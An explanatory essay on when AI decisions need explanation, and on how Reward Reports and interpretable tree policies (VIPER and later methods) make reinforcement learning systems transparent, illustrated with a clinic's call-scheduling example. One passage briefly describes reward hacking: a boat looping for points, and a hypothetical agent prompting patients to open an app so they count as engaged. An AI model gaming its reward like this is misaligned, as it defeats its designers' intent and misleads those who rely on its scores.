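Robbins accepts that some decisions need an explanation, but he objects to requiring "explicability" of AI in general. People have to explain only those actions that could harm someone, and he thinks the same should hold for machines. His example is software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. It only adds a warning to what the operator hears, so he thinks the decision to use it should depend on its accuracy. He concedes in a footnote that operators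 might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one.

Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that do need explaining. A bank, for example, can use an explanation of a refused loan only if somebody there knows which considerations are acceptable. But a bank with that knowledge could write the considerations into an ordinary program, and would not need machine learning.

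Buijsman (2023) replies in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down a rule for making it. For example, most drivers can tell whether someone else drives well and for sensible reasons, but nobody has written a complete set of rules for driving.

The clinic's staff may agree that attendance is an acceptable consideration and religion is not, but this does not determine whom they should phone. If a call raised an engaged patient's chance of staying engaged by 0.15 instead of 0.1, the best policy would be to phone everybody, not only lapsed patients. Agreeing on the considerations does not provide these numbers, but learning can. The clinic can then do what Robbins recommends and install "call only the lapsed" as an ordinary rule. His argument is therefore a better case for readable policies than against learning.

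The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a broader objection in 2020. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her as arguing that interpretability is an unclear concept and only a means to ends such as fairness and reliability, so designers should pursue those ends with whatever tools achieve them. Krishnan adds that the causes of an output do not justify it. For example, a person who is asked why she gave an answer and describes her neurons firing has not given a reason for it.

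Buijsman discusses three of the goals Krishnan considers. People want to know whether they may believe an output, and Krishnan thinks a good track record can justify believing it. They also want to prevent discrimination, which she would look for in the training data and the outcomes. Finally, they want to know what to do when they disagree with a model, and she thinks knowing which features the model uses is enough for that.

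Her proposal on discrimination works well for the clinic. An auditor can compare how often lapsed patients from different groups get a call without opening the network. This may reveal more than reading the policy would, because a rule that never mentions income can still treat poor patients differently if they lapse for different reasons. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, which also recommends judging systems by their outcomes, adds a further reason by arguing that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

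Relying on a track record works less well, because the clinic cannot count how many decisions were correct. It can only compare its patients with a control group, which measures an average, and the result may no longer apply once the policy changes.

An average can also hide serious errors. Suppose faulty records show ten of the clinic's 1,000 patients as engaged every week, so they never get a call. In the long run these ten will be engaged a third of the time instead of two thirds. Average engagement in the programme falls from 66.7% to 66.3%, which no trial of that size would detect. The ten patients could easily spot the error if somebody told them what their records show. Buijsman makes the general point that people cannot tell from a system's overall reliability whether a particular output is wrong.

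An accurate system may not improve decisions, even on average, if a person decides whether to follow its advice. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without advice and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake and relied on a system too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 of them assess 44 job applicants, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. These results suggest that the problem Robbins raises in a footnote about emergency operators is serious.

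These experiments show that a system's accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation helped little or not at all in several studies, though a few designed for a specific task did better. He proposes keeping the system out of decisions that need explaining. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. Nobody needs an explanation for a payment, and the employee can explain a refusal.

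The clinic could copy this arrangement by letting the system add patients to the call list and having a nurse decide independently about everyone else. With 1,000 patients, about 667 are engaged in an average week. If each record took a minute to review, the nurse would spend about 11 hours a week on patients who mostly do not need a call. The clinic would do better to use a rule it can explain.

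### When testing or oversight is enough

These arguments leave room for policies that nobody can follow. Testing alone is enough for a type of decision if all four of these conditions hold:

- A mistake does little harm, even if the system repeats it for the same person.
- Someone has compared outcomes with and without the system, among people like those it will serve.
- The policy in use is the one that was tested, or the developer repeats the test after each significant change.
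- Nobody has to judge case by case whether to overrule the system. If somebody does, the test must measure the results that the person and the system achieve together.

Robbins argues that the need for explanation depends on possible harm, and the first condition extends this view to repeated decisions. If the clinic fails to phone a lapsed patient once, it loses 3.06 points, but if it never phones her, her expected total falls by about half, from 47.50 to 24.32. Someone who looked at the decisions one at a time would consider each trivial.

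The other conditions come from the replies to Krishnan. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote makes a similar proposal for healthcare. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working reliably in new settings or clinicians from making good decisions with it.

Oversight alone is enough if the overseer can reach the decision from her own evidence, has time to do so and can give her reasons to the person affected. The insurance employee meets this standard, but a nurse who works through a list the system supplies does not, even if she is officially allowed to ignore it.

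If a system fails both tests, the questions in the table determine what else it needs. It needs an interpretable policy if someone has to predict or correct its behaviour in situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test. It needs explainability if an affected person could use an explanation to correct a mistake or change what happens next, or has a legal right to one. Even a system that passes needs transparency, because outsiders cannot check the conditions unless they know what the system is for, how its developers tested it and when it last changed.

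The clinic's system fails the first condition because it might never phone some patients, so patients must be able to find out why they were not called, however well the system does in a trial. Software that picks a pupil's next exercise probably meets the conditions if a trial has shown that pupils learn more with it. A badly chosen exercise wastes a few minutes, and a pupil who keeps getting exercises that are too easy can notice and complain. If the school used the software's estimate of a pupil's knowledge to decide whether she passes the year, she would need an explanation.

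## Disclosing the objective, the data and the changes

An organisation makes a system transparent by publishing facts about it, and for reinforcement learning the most important fact is the reward function. In the clinic example, the penalty for a call determines which patients get help, and nobody can see it by reading the policy.

### How a price decides who gets a call

The clinic deducts 2 points for each call because somebody on its staff chose that number. To find out how much depends on the choice, let $c$ be the penalty, and let $D$ be the amount by which an engaged patient is worth more than a lapsed one while the clinic phones only the lapsed. Subtracting the Bellman equation for a lapsed patient from the one for an engaged patient gives

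$$D = 10 + c + 0.36\,D, \quad \text{so} \quad D = \frac{10 + c}{0.64}$$

A call raises an engaged patient's chance of being engaged next week by 0.1, which is worth $0.09\,D$ after discounting. This exceeds $c$ only if $c$ is below about 1.64. A call raises a lapsed patient's chance by 0.3, which is worth $0.27\,D$ and exceeds $c$ as long as $c$ is below about 7.30. The results for a clinic with 1,000 patients are as follows.

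| Penalty per call | Best policy | Calls in an average week | Patients engaged in an average week |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.64 | phone everybody | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1.64 to 7.30 | phone only the lapsed | 333 | 667 |
| above 7.30 | phone nobody | 0 | 333 |

If the staff raised the penalty from 1.6 to 1.7, the clinic would make about 667 fewer calls a week, and about 133 fewer patients would be engaged. If they raised it from 1.7 to 7.2, nothing would change.

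The clinic should also publish what the 2-point penalty for a call means in money, because few people have an opinion about points. Suppose a call takes 10 euros' worth of staff time. Since an engaged week earns 10 points and a call loses 2, the clinic is valuing an engaged week at 50 euros. It would phone everybody if it valued the week at more than about 61 euros, and nobody if it valued it at less than about 14. Patients, nurses and funders can debate those amounts.

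### What to record

The reward function is one of several choices that people make before and during training. The clinic could disclose them like this, again with invented details:

| Item | What the clinic would publish |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 10 points for each week that a patient starts engaged, minus 2 for each call |
| Who chose the weights, and why | The head nurse, in January, from the cost of staff time. Below 1.64 the system would phone everybody, and above 7.30 nobody. |
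| Time horizon | A discount factor of 0.9 per week, so a benefit counts half as much after about six and a half weeks |
| Information left out | Earlier lapses, the patient's language, distance from the clinic |
| Training data or simulator | Two years of attendance records, with very few calls to engaged patients |
| Limits on actions | At most one call per patient per week, and none to people who have opted out |
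| Updates | Date, version of the policy, who now gets different treatment, and the reason for the change |

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for such facts. One of its examples is MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. MovieLens uses an ordinary prediction model, but its operators keep retraining it on new ratings, so it raises many of the same questions as reinforcement learning. It ranks films by a weighted sum of the rating it predicts the user will give (0.9) and the film's recent popularity (0.1). The MovieLens report justifies this mixture with evidence that it improved user satisfaction, and notes that popularity did not count before version 4.0, released in November 2014.

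The same report explains why MovieLens stopped requiring new users to rate 15 films before they got recommendations. The task took an average of 6.8 minutes, and 12.6% of them never finished it. An outsider can judge whether that was a good reason, but couldn't if the entry read only "improved sign-up".

### Three kinds of feedback

A description of a learning system can be accurate when published and become wrong later. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of feedback that can cause this. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates all three with a thermostat.

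In *control feedback*, the system reacts to what it observes, but its rule stays the same. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold, and the clinic phones a patient because she has lapsed.

In *behavioural feedback*, the results of past actions change the rule. A smart thermostat may learn to heat more aggressively in winter. The clinic's agent may learn that calls achieve less than it had estimated and start phoning different people.

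In *exogenous feedback*, the world outside the designer's model changes in response to the system. People in a warmer house may dress differently. In the clinic, receptionists might stop reminding patients about their sessions because they assume the system does it. More patients would then lapse, and nothing in the agent's state would show why. Lambert and colleagues consider this feedback difficult to predict by definition, so they recommend documenting how the agent and its surroundings develop.

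Older kinds of documentation cover little of this. A model card describes a trained model's recommended uses, test results and known ethical problems, and a datasheet describes why and how people collected a dataset. Suppose two clinics both phone only lapsed patients, one with a penalty of 2 and the other with a penalty of 7. Their policies and results are identical, so their model cards could be identical too. Then the number of lapsed patients who return after a call falls from 40 in 100 to 35. After retraining, the first clinic would keep phoning lapsed patients and the second would stop phoning anyone. A reader who knew the two reward functions could have predicted this.

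Publishing a new model card after every update would help, but Gilbert and colleagues argue it would not be enough. Model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would show they were wrong. An organisation could add this information to a model card, though, so the content matters more than the name of the document.

### Four design choices and their risks

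*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* links four design choices to four risks. The first is how far ahead the agent plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may drive very slowly to save fuel for junctions miles away. The white paper links this choice to the risk of an "inappropriate flow" of information, because planning further ahead requires more data from more places. A clinic that planned a year ahead would benefit from knowing who is about to move house, and might start asking for housing records.

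The definition of the reward can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as the boat did when it looped to collect points. If the clinic counted any patient who opened its app as engaged, the agent could learn to prompt patients to open the app, whether or not they took part in anything.

Designers also decide what the agent can observe. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a white paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, points out that a car whose sensors cover only the road surface leaves pedestrians to look out for themselves. It uses the term "regulatory capture" for the resulting risk that a company's choice of inputs becomes the standard to which public bodies adapt. The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees.

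The last choice is to train several agents together. The white paper connects this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once others learn to respond to it. Its example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the market.

These pairings are rather loose. Goodhart's law, for example, can apply when there is only one system and people who adapt to it. The list is more useful as a set of prompts for designers than as a theory of what goes wrong.

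### A Reward Report, section by section

A Reward Report has six sections. The most complete example is about Project Flow, a real simulator for traffic that includes self-driving cars. In this hypothetical scenario, the simulator's developers used it to train a system for Caltrans, California's transport department, that smooths traffic at a freeway exit near Oakland and Berkeley. The system recommends speeds and lanes to self-driving cars, which influence the traffic around them.

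**System details** covers who built the system, who runs it, when the reward function applies and whom to contact. In the example, the Project Flow team built the system and Caltrans has run it on a trial basis since 1 January 2021.

**Optimisation intent** covers the goal, the reason for using a learning method, the measures in the reward function, and known failures. At each step of 0.2 seconds, the agent earns

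$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max\,[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

Here $v(t)$ is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between controlled car $i$ and the car ahead. The agent loses points for any gap shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is 1 second, and $\alpha$, the weight on this penalty, is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one controlled car follows half a second behind the car ahead, the agent earns $25 - 5 - 0.05 = 19.95$ points for that step.

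The report describes the aims in plain language as avoiding collisions, keeping a consistent speed and keeping a steady distance, but the formula weights them unequally. The agent loses as few points for following half a second behind another vehicle as for slowing the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. A collision has no penalty of its own, but it ends the simulated run, so the agent loses the points it could still have earned.

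This section also lists "oversight metrics", which the operators watch but leave out of the reward. For the freeway exit, these metrics include the number of vehicles that leave per hour and the longest time any vehicle spends in the area.

**Institutional interface** covers which agencies and groups the system affects, whether the system offers explanations, and how people can challenge it. Oakland and Berkeley can contest the system's performance every six weeks. The answer on recourse includes no way for an individual driver or resident to do so.

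**Implementation** covers the inputs, the learning method, the data and the limits on actions. The policy is a neural network whose inputs are the speed and lane of each controlled car, the speeds of the cars in front and behind, and the gaps to them. Vehicle type is not an input. Each car keeps final control over its own acceleration, and only a fixed number of cars can take part at once.

**Evaluation** covers how the designers tested the system and how far the tests apply to real use. The system has to do at least as well as average traffic did before its introduction.

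**System maintenance** covers how often the operators review the report, which events trigger an extra review, and the changelog. A collision or near miss is one such trigger. The changelog contains six entries:

- **8 October 2020:** The designers write a first report after tests in simulation.
- **1 January 2021:** The system goes into service, with a review every six weeks.
- **14 February:** Results on the road fall short of the simulation, so the designers lengthen the simulated stretch from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the agent.
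- **1 April:** Caltrans reports that the system holds up diesel vehicles. The agencies add oversight metrics for these vehicles but leave the reward function alone.
- **15 May:** Officials note that far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit. They change nothing.
- **12 June:** Residents of nearby Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles. Officials consult the earlier entries, identify the system as the cause and set up a taskforce.

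All the main performance measures were within their limits in June because neither they nor the reward function covered streets in Emeryville. The log helped officials find the cause, but nobody had to act on the April entry, so the problem continued for another ten weeks. The example is fictional, so it shows how a changelog could help but is not evidence that one does.

The example also contains mistakes of a kind that readers can catch only if the figures are public. It divides a simulated hour into 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, although an hour has 18,000 such steps. One passage dates the first record of the diesel problem to February, but the log gives April.

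### Has anyone adopted the format?

There is little evidence that organisations have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote reports on MovieLens, Project Flow, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and, with help from Meta's team, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. They also opened a public repository for contributions and, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, ran a workshop in June 2022 where attendees could draft their own examples. None of this shows that an organisation keeps a Reward Report for a system it operates, and it is unclear whether any did by 2026.

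### Objections to disclosure

A patient may not understand a report even when it is complete. Gilbert (2022), in a summary of *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, acknowledges that many questions remain, including how to apply the format to behaviour that is difficult to interpret. The white paper is aimed at regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations. The usual reply is that most people will never need to read the report themselves, because one competent reader can raise the alarm on behalf of thousands of patients. Relying on such readers works well for the objective, but it does not help a patient who wants to know why she got no call.

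People who learn the rule may also exploit it. Suppose some engaged patients learn that the clinic phones only lapsed patients, and skip a session to get a call. If this lowered an engaged patient's chance of staying engaged without a call from 0.8 to 0.7, the share of engaged patients would fall from 67% to 57%. A retrained agent would then phone everybody, raising the number of calls for 1,000 patients from about 429 to 1,000 a week. Secrecy would not prevent this for long, since patients can work out such a simple rule from their own experience. The clinic could publish the reward function and its effects, but give the exact rule only to auditors. It could also base its decisions on something harder to fake than a missed session.

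Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. But a company can disclose a system's objective without disclosing its method. The MuZero report states that the system learns to win games, although DeepMind had not released the full code. The clinic's two weights would be of little use to a competitor without the clinic's data. The objection is stronger where the weights are commercially valuable, as they may be for a video platform that trades off viewing time against other goals, but the public also has the most reason to want the weights in those cases. Disclosure to a regulator is a workable compromise, and European law already makes a similar one for explanations.

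Privacy limits what an organisation can publish about its training data. The first version of MovieLens was trained on about 2.8 million ratings by 72,000 users of an older site. The owner withdrew that dataset in 2004, and privacy concerns have kept it unavailable since. A clinic's attendance records are more sensitive than film ratings, but the clinic can still describe how it collected them, which patients they cover and what is missing. It can also let an auditor examine the originals under a duty of confidentiality, though the public then has to trust the auditor.

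Reports go out of date. If a system retrains every week and its operators revise the report every six weeks, the report may describe a policy that is five versions old. A program can keep much of the record automatically, by storing each version, the data behind it and a count of the patients whom the new policy would treat differently. People then need to write an entry only when that count passes a preset threshold, or when they change the reward, the inputs or the limits on actions. This works less well for exogenous feedback, because a program cannot detect a change that nobody measures.

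### How to recognise an empty disclosure

An organisation can fill in every field of a template and reveal very little. The report on BlenderBot 3 has several gaps of this kind, often because Meta had not published the facts. An assessor should be suspicious in the following cases:

- **The objective has no formula or weights.** The BlenderBot report describes the reward as minimising safety risk. Elsewhere it lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as performance measures, without explaining how the two combine.
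- **Nobody can say what a different weight would do.** The assessor can ask for the policy at half and at double the current penalty. The clinic's answer would be that a penalty of 1 leads to calls for everybody, while a penalty of 4 changes nothing.
- **An answer would fit almost any system.** For the environment and its dynamics, the BlenderBot report offers "Online environment, personal computers". The field on measurement is blank.
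- **There are no rejected alternatives.** Gilbert and colleagues want designers to list the inputs and measures they considered but left out. An empty list suggests either that they considered none or that they would rather not discuss them.
- **Every published measure is already part of the reward.** Training pushes these numbers up, so they are the least likely to reveal harm.
- **No event would force a review.** As of January 2023, Meta's team had specified none for BlenderBot and had not said how often it would retrain the model.
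- **The changelog has no reasons, or no entries for periods in which the system's behaviour changed.**
- **Nobody can reproduce a past decision.** The assessor picks a patient and a week, asks for the policy version and the record that the system used, and runs the decision again. If the clinic cannot supply both, or the result differs, its changelog is not a reliable account of what the system did.

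## Building a policy that people can read

A patient who has read the clinic's reward function knows what the clinic wants, but if a neural network picks the patients, even the nurse can't predict who will get a call. To make the policy interpretable, the designer has to choose inputs that people understand and a form they can follow, then find a good policy in that form, either by learning it directly or by copying a network.

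### Readable inputs

Even a short rule is of limited use if nobody can check its inputs, for example when a neural network decides which patients count as lapsed. Glanois and colleagues therefore treat interpretable inputs as a first step towards interpretable reinforcement learning.

An agent that plays Atari games usually receives only pixels as input, and nobody could make sense of a rule about the brightness of one pixel. Researchers who want readable policies instead give the agent the positions of objects, such as the ball and the paddle. If another neural network has to find those objects in the image, the reader has to trust that network. The clinic doesn't need such a network, because its records already contain facts such as attendance, which a nurse can look up and a patient can dispute.

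Too many inputs make a policy hard to follow, even if each one is clear. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) built about 40,000 small policies for control tasks and games, then fitted a statistical model to predict how long a computer needs to work through one decision of a good policy. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the model's predictive power.

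### The form of the policy

The clinic could write its policy in several forms:

| Form | Example | What makes it hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | If the patient missed last week's session, phone her. | Many rules, especially if their order matters |
| Decision tree | Did she miss last week's session? If so, does she live within half an hour? | Many levels of questions |
| Equation | Add 3 points per missed week and subtract 1 per 10 km of distance. Phone if the total is above 2. | Many terms, or weights with no obvious meaning |
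| Program | Phone after each missed week, but after four calls without success send a letter and stop. | Loops, and memory of earlier steps |

In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly. Twenty of these use a hierarchy, in which a top-level policy picks a task, such as winning a patient back, and a lower-level policy carries it out. Another 34 works copy an existing policy into a readable form, and half of them use decision trees.

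An ordinary decision tree tests one input at each branch, so each test is easy to understand. Such trees work well with categorical inputs, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). They are less suited to controlling a walking robot, because the right force on a joint varies smoothly with several angles and speeds at once, and a tree can only approximate this with many small steps. An *oblique* tree, which tests a weighted sum of inputs at each branch, needs fewer tests, but each one is harder to understand.

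### Learning directly or copying a network

Designers train a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters in the direction that improves the results. This doesn't work on an ordinary decision tree, because moving the threshold in one question slightly usually changes nothing, but sometimes abruptly changes the action for a whole set of patients.

SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), gets round this by adapting the training so that a tree can learn from the same gradual updates as a network. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses a search instead. It starts with a random tree, calculates how much each state is worth under that tree, looks for the tree of a fixed depth that improves on it most, and repeats. The search requires known transition probabilities, which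 the clinic would have to estimate.

The alternative is distillation, in which designers first train a network and then fit a simpler policy, called a surrogate policy, to its decisions. They can use the best available training methods for the network, and fitting a tree to labelled examples is routine. But in a 2024 workshop paper, Kohler and colleagues warned that distilled trees often grow too large to understand. They added that directly learned policies are simpler, but that training them is less stable and has less theory behind it.

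Xiong and colleagues describe another problem with distillation, an "imitation gap" in which the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best large policy. A small tree that copies a network may therefore use up its few questions on decisions that hardly affect the reward.

### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

VIPER, a widely used distillation method, reduces this problem by giving more weight to decisions where a mistake is expensive. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it to produce policies whose safety a computer can prove. It works as follows:

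1. Train a neural network and keep its Q-values.
2. Run the network and record the states it encounters.
3. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
4. Weight each state by how much the worst action would cost.
5. Draw a sample of the records in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it with a standard algorithm.
6. Run the new tree, record the states that it encounters, and add them to the old records. Repeat from step 3.
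7. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in tests.

Step 6 is necessary because a tree that makes mistakes gets into situations the network avoids. If the tree did not phone lapsed patients, many of them would soon have been away for months. The network's own records would contain few such patients, so the tree could not learn from those records what to do next.

The weight in step 4 is the value of the state minus the lowest Q-value in that state:

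$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

In the clinic example, the weight is $66.25 - 65.94 = 0.31$ for an engaged patient and $47.50 - 44.44 = 3.06$ for a lapsed one. One record of a lapsed patient therefore counts almost as much as ten records of engaged patients.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights by proving that the total reward a copy loses equals the sum of the losses from its individual mistakes, counted over the states that the copy itself visits. This holds for the clinic. If nobody phones a lapsed patient, she spends a discounted total of 7.57 weeks lapsed. Each of those weeks includes a mistake that loses 3.0625 points, for a total of 23.18. Her value falls by the same amount, from 47.50 to 24.32.

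Counting a policy's mistakes without weighing their consequences can be badly misleading. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one policy agrees with the best policy at every step but one and earns no reward, while another disagrees at every step but one and earns almost the maximum.

### What VIPER achieved in 2018

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on simulated tasks. For the Atari game Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes (counting both questions and endings) that won every point, as the network did. An older method that doesn't use the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

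The trees were much easier to check by computer. One test measured how far the inputs in Pong could change before the policy chose a different action. The test took under 3 seconds per situation for the tree. For a comparable network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

People would find the Pong tree harder to read because it contains 384 questions, and the half-cheetah tree contains 4,878. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also criticizes deep VIPER trees because people cannot do the computations themselves, although they can always trace which conditions led to an action.

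### How readable policies compare with networks now

In recent tests, trees match neural networks on simple tasks and fall well behind on some complex ones. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the endings where the tree names an action. Six of the results are as follows, with higher scores being better:

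| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft, with on-off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Landing a spacecraft, with adjustable engines | 262 | 236 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree did better than the network on the first landing task, perhaps because the network had overfitted. On half-cheetah, the tree scored 44% lower than the network. Ringer and Tokic suspect the limit on leaves was too tight for the complex tasks. Even so, their half-cheetah tree scored higher than both the tree and the network from 2018. The set-ups may differ, but the gap now seems wide mainly because networks have improved.

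Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees' least-used branches and restored any whose removal lowered the reward too much. For landing with adjustable engines, this cut the number of leaves from 1,024 to 32 and the average score from 236 to 206. Researchers usually count this task as solved at 200. However, scores varied a lot between landings, and versions with about 120 leaves did worse than the one with 32, so the effect of each cut on the score was hard to predict.

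Kohler and colleagues compared small trees, oblique trees, equations and small networks, and no form was best on every task. The best compromise between reward and readability was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, so that failure is not evidence against trees in particular.

Directly learned trees can be much smaller. Xiong and colleagues found a policy with eight rules for a game in which a tiger chases an antelope around a grid with 625 possible states. Their search handled problems with up to 7,958 states in an hour, though not always well. On one problem, it made no progress from a random start and succeeded only when it started from a tree that another method had found.

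None of these tests involved decisions about people. Many such decisions depend on a few recorded facts, which makes them more like the simple tasks than like controlling a running robot, but this is an analogy rather than evidence. Conversation is much more complex, and nobody has a decision tree that could replace a chatbot.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for such decisions from the start, because a separate explanation of a black box will be wrong in some cases. If the explanation always matched the black box, she reasons, organisations could use the explanation instead.

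She calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences.

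A short model also reduces clerical errors because staff have fewer entries to type. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. People who can read a model can also improve its data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant gains.

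Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal to require an organisation that wants to use a black box to prove that no readable model performs nearly as well. Rudin's weaker proposal would only require the organisation to report how well readable methods perform.

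A worse policy harms people, however clear it is. If a readable dosing policy lost as much performance as the half-cheetah tree did, a hospital could hardly justify using it. Rudin's proposals permit a black box that performs better. The disagreement is over how often black boxes perform better in high-stakes decisions, and who has to show it. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but her examples are predictions from tables of meaningful facts, not sequences of actions.

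Such a claim is harder to prove for reinforcement learning, because the clinic's records don't show what a different policy would have achieved. Failing to find a good tree also doesn't prove that none exists. For small problems with known transition probabilities, an exact search can determine whether there is a good tree of a given size. According to Xiong and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind could handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states. For larger problems, Rudin's weaker proposal is more practical. An organisation that wants to use a black box to make decisions about people should at least have to try a readable policy and publish the difference in performance.

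A readable policy may well cost more to develop. Rudin concedes that building one takes expertise and computing time, and that a company may struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

### The price of a simple rule

Suppose that half of the clinic's 1,000 patients live far away, and that a call does less to bring them back. It raises a lapsed distant patient's chance of being engaged next week from 0.1 to 0.15, instead of to 0.4. Everything else stays the same. The results for distant patients are:

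| Rule for distant patients | Value if engaged now | Value if lapsed now | Engaged in an average week |
|---|---|---|---|
| phone only the engaged | 54.29 | 25.71 | 50% |
| phone everybody | 52.31 | 21.54 | 60% |
| phone nobody | 51.35 | 24.32 | 33% |
| phone only the lapsed | 47.95 | 19.04 | 43% |

For distant patients, the best policy is to call only the engaged, the reverse of the policy for nearby patients. Being engaged is worth 28.57 points more than being lapsed, and each call deducts 2 points. Calling a lapsed patient raises her chance of being engaged by 0.05, which is worth 1.29 points after discounting. Calling an engaged patient raises it by 0.1, which is worth 2.57. If the clinic applied "call only the lapsed" to distant patients, it would score lower than if it never called them.

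The fuller rule is to phone nearby patients when they have lapsed and distant patients while they are engaged. A tree can express this with two questions per patient, one about attendance and one about distance. An equation that adds up points for each answer cannot, whatever the weights. Lapsing alone would have to add enough points to trigger a call, and so would living far away, yet a patient with both would have to score below the threshold.

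If the clinic used one rule for everybody, the best choice would be to phone every patient every week. On average, this would score 2.3 points lower per engaged patient and 3.1 points lower per lapsed patient than the fuller rule, because it leaves out distance.

A designer who distilled a network would not necessarily find this single rule. Suppose a network follows the fuller rule, and the designer copies it into a tree that may ask only about attendance. The records from an average week would look like this:

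| Patients | Number | Network's action | Weight per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearby, engaged | 333 | wait | 0.31 |
| distant, engaged | 250 | call | 0.57 |
| nearby, lapsed | 167 | call | 3.06 |
| distant, lapsed | 250 | wait | 0.71 |

If each record counts equally, "wait" outnumbers "call" by 333 to 250 among engaged patients and by 250 to 167 among lapsed patients. The tree's rule would then be to phone nobody, which is the worst of the four simple rules for these patients. With VIPER's weights, "call" outweighs "wait" by 143 to 104 among engaged patients and by 510 to 179 among lapsed patients, so the rule would be to phone everybody. Here the weights lead to the best single rule, but they are not guaranteed to do so in every case.

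The fuller rule earns the most points, but under it the clinic gives up on distant patients as soon as they lapse. A lapsed distant patient takes ten weeks on average to return without calls, and would take just under seven with a call every week. Some staff may find it unacceptable to withhold help from people who have dropped out, particularly if the distant patients are also poorer.

They can work out that phoning all distant patients would lower the value by about 2 points for an engaged patient and 4 for a lapsed one, because the score includes the cost of the calls. It would also raise the share of distant patients who are engaged in an average week from 50% to 60%. This would be the best policy if the penalty per call were below about 1.38, which means valuing an engaged week at more than about 72 euros. A network trained on the same rewards would also abandon lapsed distant patients,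 but nobody could see this by reading it. The readable rule shows staff that there is an ethical question, although it doesn't settle it.

### Measuring readability

The number of leaves or nodes is the most common measure of how readable a tree is. This measure suits an auditor who has to know the whole policy. The length of a path matters more to a nurse, who follows only one path through the tree to check a recommendation.

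Kohler and colleagues estimate the effort of reading a policy without recruiting human volunteers. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as a plain program that does one operation after another, because otherwise the results would depend on how cleverly someone coded each policy. Trees were easier than networks when measured by time, but a network could be easier than a tree when measured by size.

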